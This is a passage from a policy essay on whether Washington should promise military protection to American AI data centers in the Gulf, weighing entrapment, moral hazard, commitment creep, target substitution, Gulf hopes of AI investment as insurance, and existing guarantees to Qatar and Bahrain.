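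Banka cites the political scientist Michael Beckley, who found that clear cases of entrapment are rare. One reason is that American officials write escape clauses into their alliances. Another is that small states next to large enemies tend to be careful. Banka finds that the Baltic states avoided escalation in moments of tension with Russia, and the UAE was also cautious in 2026 when it restored flights and trade with Iran. But Beckley thinks the riskiest allies are those strong enough to start a war but too weak to finish it, which fairly describes several Gulf monarchies.

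If an escape clause limits Washington's promise to attacks that the host did nothing to provoke, Iran can always say that the host provoked it, and the host will wonder whether the promise means anything. Banka describes this as the basic dilemma of alliances, in which reducing the risk of entrapment increases the ally's fear of abandonment.

In 2026 it was mostly the Gulf states, rather than Washington, that were entrapped. The United States and Israel started the war, and Iran fired at the Gulf states. Joseph Farsakh writes in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* that Washington did not meaningfully consult Gulf governments before the strikes began. A fair agreement would have to address this problem too, since a host has at least as much reason to worry about American decisions as Washington has to worry about Emirati ones.

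### Moral hazard in choosing sites

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the loss. Banka quotes a comparison between protected allies and insured drivers, who can be a little less careful. A technology company might similarly build a data center in Abu Dhabi instead of Louisiana to save on electricity if it expected the Navy to protect the data center at taxpayers' expense.

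A promise to retaliate probably creates less moral hazard than it seems to. Amazon would still have strong reasons to avoid dangerous places, because the promise would not pay for repairs, restore lost data or bring back customers. The backup insurance Harding suggests would weaken those reasons much more, because it would cover the loss.

The promise might also lead investors and host governments to overestimate the protection, which is the larger worry. Brookings points out that no agreement with the host state can guarantee a data center's physical safety. If lenders assume that an American guarantee ensures that safety, they will finance sites they should have rejected.

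Washington could limit its promise to sites whose owners keep spare capacity in another country, shield their transformers and help pay for local air defense. It could also refuse to cover the largest training clusters, which would discourage companies from putthem in the Gulf. The government has some experience with this kind of bargaining because it already attaches security conditions to chip exports. But companies would lobby hard to weaken the conditions, and the site would already be built by the time a dispute arose.

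### A commitment that grows

In less than a year, the Reagan administration went from protecting eleven tankers to protecting neutral ships in general. Protecting data centers would create similar pressure to expand the commitment. Most of the G42 campus in Abu Dhabi has not been built yet, so a promise that covered it by name could end up covering a site many times larger without anyone in Washington deciding to extend it.

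Other companies would then ask for the same treatment. Washington would find it hard to explain to Microsoft, or to the Saudi government, why it would fight for OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi and not for theirs. Brookings compares the danger to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it thinks AI infrastructure is unlikely to become that concentrated.

Weinberger's report shows how a limited promise becomes hard to keep limited. It described the reflagging as a small step, but warned that a retreat would make the Gulf states doubt American commitments generally and signal to Iran and the Soviet Union that the United States no longer considered the Gulf vital. An official can use that argument against ending any promise, however small it was at first. The report also underestimated the danger of the mission, rating the risk to American naval forces as low ten months before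 a mine nearly sank the Roberts.

Banka, who is generally skeptical about entrapment, concedes that the United States has taken on a larger burden in the Baltic states than it expected when they joined NATO.

An expiry date would help contain the promise, as would a limit on how much compute it covers, which only a vote in Congress could raise. The 1988 expansion stayed under control partly because the Iran-Iraq War ended that summer. A data center might operate for decades, with no equivalent moment when everyone can agree that protection is no longer needed.

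### Attacks on something else

A credible promise to defend one target makes others more attractive to an attacker, as Kuwait learned from the attack on its Sea Island oil terminal. An attacker deterred from hitting an American data center in the UAE could hit a power station, an airport or a desalination plant instead. Farsakh mentions the undersea cables that connect Gulf data centers to Africa and Asia through the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea. Cutting them would disconnect many of a data center's customers without damaging the building.

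The company might count this as a success, but the host country could easily be worse off. The UAE gets most of its drinking water from desalination and would surely rather lose some servers than a desalination plant.

Attackers deterred from one target don't always attack another. Iran would presumably have chosen the data center because it offered the best return, so other targets should be worth less to it, and some would not seem worth attacking at all. The list of protected sites could also include the power and cooling systems a data center depends on. Extending it to everything of value in the UAE would amount to a promise to defend the whole country.

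### AI investment as insurance

Gulf governments had been hoping for something close to that. Shortly before the war, Semafor quoted Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "AI is the mother of all insurance policies." The theory, which Semafor called untested, was that Washington would have to protect the Gulf if Google, Microsoft and OpenAI depended on it.

Farsakh estimates that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States. They were aiming for 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity. An Emirati fund, MGX, was a founding partner in the American Stargate project.

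When the war came, Iran attacked the Gulf states anyway. Farsakh reports that officials and advisers there are asking whether their alignment with Washington had made them safer or made them targets, and he leans toward the second answer. The UAE, which had formal relations with Israel and worked closely with its intelligence services, suffered the most. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait had kept more distance, and he writes that Iran attacked them less fiercely.

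ACLED's counts support this only in part. In the first round of fighting, the UAE suffered the most attacks on non-military sites, and Qatar suffered far fewer. But Kuwait suffered more than Bahrain, even though Bahrain, like the UAE, had established relations with Israel. This may be partly because Kuwait borders Iraq, where several militias allied with Iran operate. Alignment also can't explain why Iran then rarely attacked the UAE, since the UAE kept its ties to the United States and Israel.

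Keeping a distance did not protect any country's economy either. Farsakh recommends Kuwait and Qatar as models for the other Gulf states, but he cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long war could shrink their economies by as much as 14 percent each, compared with about 5 percent for the UAE and 3 percent for Saudi Arabia.

Farsakh also states that Amazon's Gulf infrastructure was processing targeting data for American operations while it hosted local banks. If that were true, the American link would have exposed the host very directly. But the Just Security analysis found no public evidence that any military was using the sites Iran hit, so the claim needs more support than Farsakh gives it.

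The insurance theory appears to have failed as protection in wartime, but it may still work to get Washington's attention. Investors have not given up on it entirely. Farsakh notes that the Canadian firm Brookfield is going ahead with a $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

### The China card

Kuwait got the United States to reflag its tankers by talking to Moscow, and a Gulf government could try the same tactic with Beijing. Farsakh warns that leaders who feel endangered by their partnership with the United States will look for better terms elsewhere, although he does not expect them to move their technology investments.

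American policy has made allies' threat to look elsewhere for AI more believable. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes how Washington ordered the developer Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals' access to its most capable models. The order briefly took the models offline worldwide. European officials saw this as a warning about who controls the AI they rely on, and some customers reportedly switched to openly available Chinese models. A Gulf ministry that runs its services on American AI could draw the same conclusion.

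But China is offering equipment, not the naval protection that Moscow offered Kuwait. To keep that equipment out of Gulf data centers, Washington can offer better chips, easier licenses or more reliable access to models, all of which are smaller commitments than a promise to fight. A security guarantee would be the wrong way to compete, and it would still bind Washington long after the competition over chip sales had changed.

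### Existing guarantees

Semafor reports that in 2025 Qatar got a non-binding American security guarantee after Iran struck Doha in June, and Saudi Arabia secured a strategic defense agreement with the United States. It attributes both commitments more to old-fashioned lobbying than to investment in AI.

Qatar's guarantee is the more interesting of the two because it mentions infrastructure. President Trump issued it as an executive order in the autumn of 2025, a few weeks after Israel had also struck Doha. Under the order, the United States will regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or "critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security, and will respond with "lawful and appropriate measures," which may be diplomatic, economic or military. A large data center could plausibly count as critical infrastructure, whoever owned it.

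Iran attacked Qatar anyway, months later. Farsakh writes that strikes on the state energy company's plants at Ras Laffan stopped production of liquefied natural gas and pushed European gas prices to their highest level in four years. The plants are clearly critical infrastructure. Like the strikes on Amazon, these happened in wartime, so they are weak evidence of how the guarantee would work in peacetime. Qatar suffered fewer attacks than most of its neighbors, but its better relations with Tehran may explain that.

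Bahrain, where Iran hit Amazon, has had a security agreement with the United States since 2023. If someone attacks or threatens either country, the agreement calls for senior officials to consult immediately and decide then how to respond. It does not promise retaliation or single out American companies.

A president's successor can also revoke an executive order immediately, whereas making a treaty would require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A company deciding whether to spend $38 billion on a data center has to consider what several presidents might do.

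Congress has so far taken a smaller step. Balents reports that the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up an AI steering committee, which will assess adversaries' progress and the risks to infrastructure and is due to report by January 2027. Balents also suggests extending Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense program, to AI data centers, which the Pentagon has not done. She is thinking partly of northern Virginia, where more than 300 data centers are a short drive from the Pentagon. If interceptors remain scarce, sites in Abu Dhabi will compete with those in Virginia for protection.
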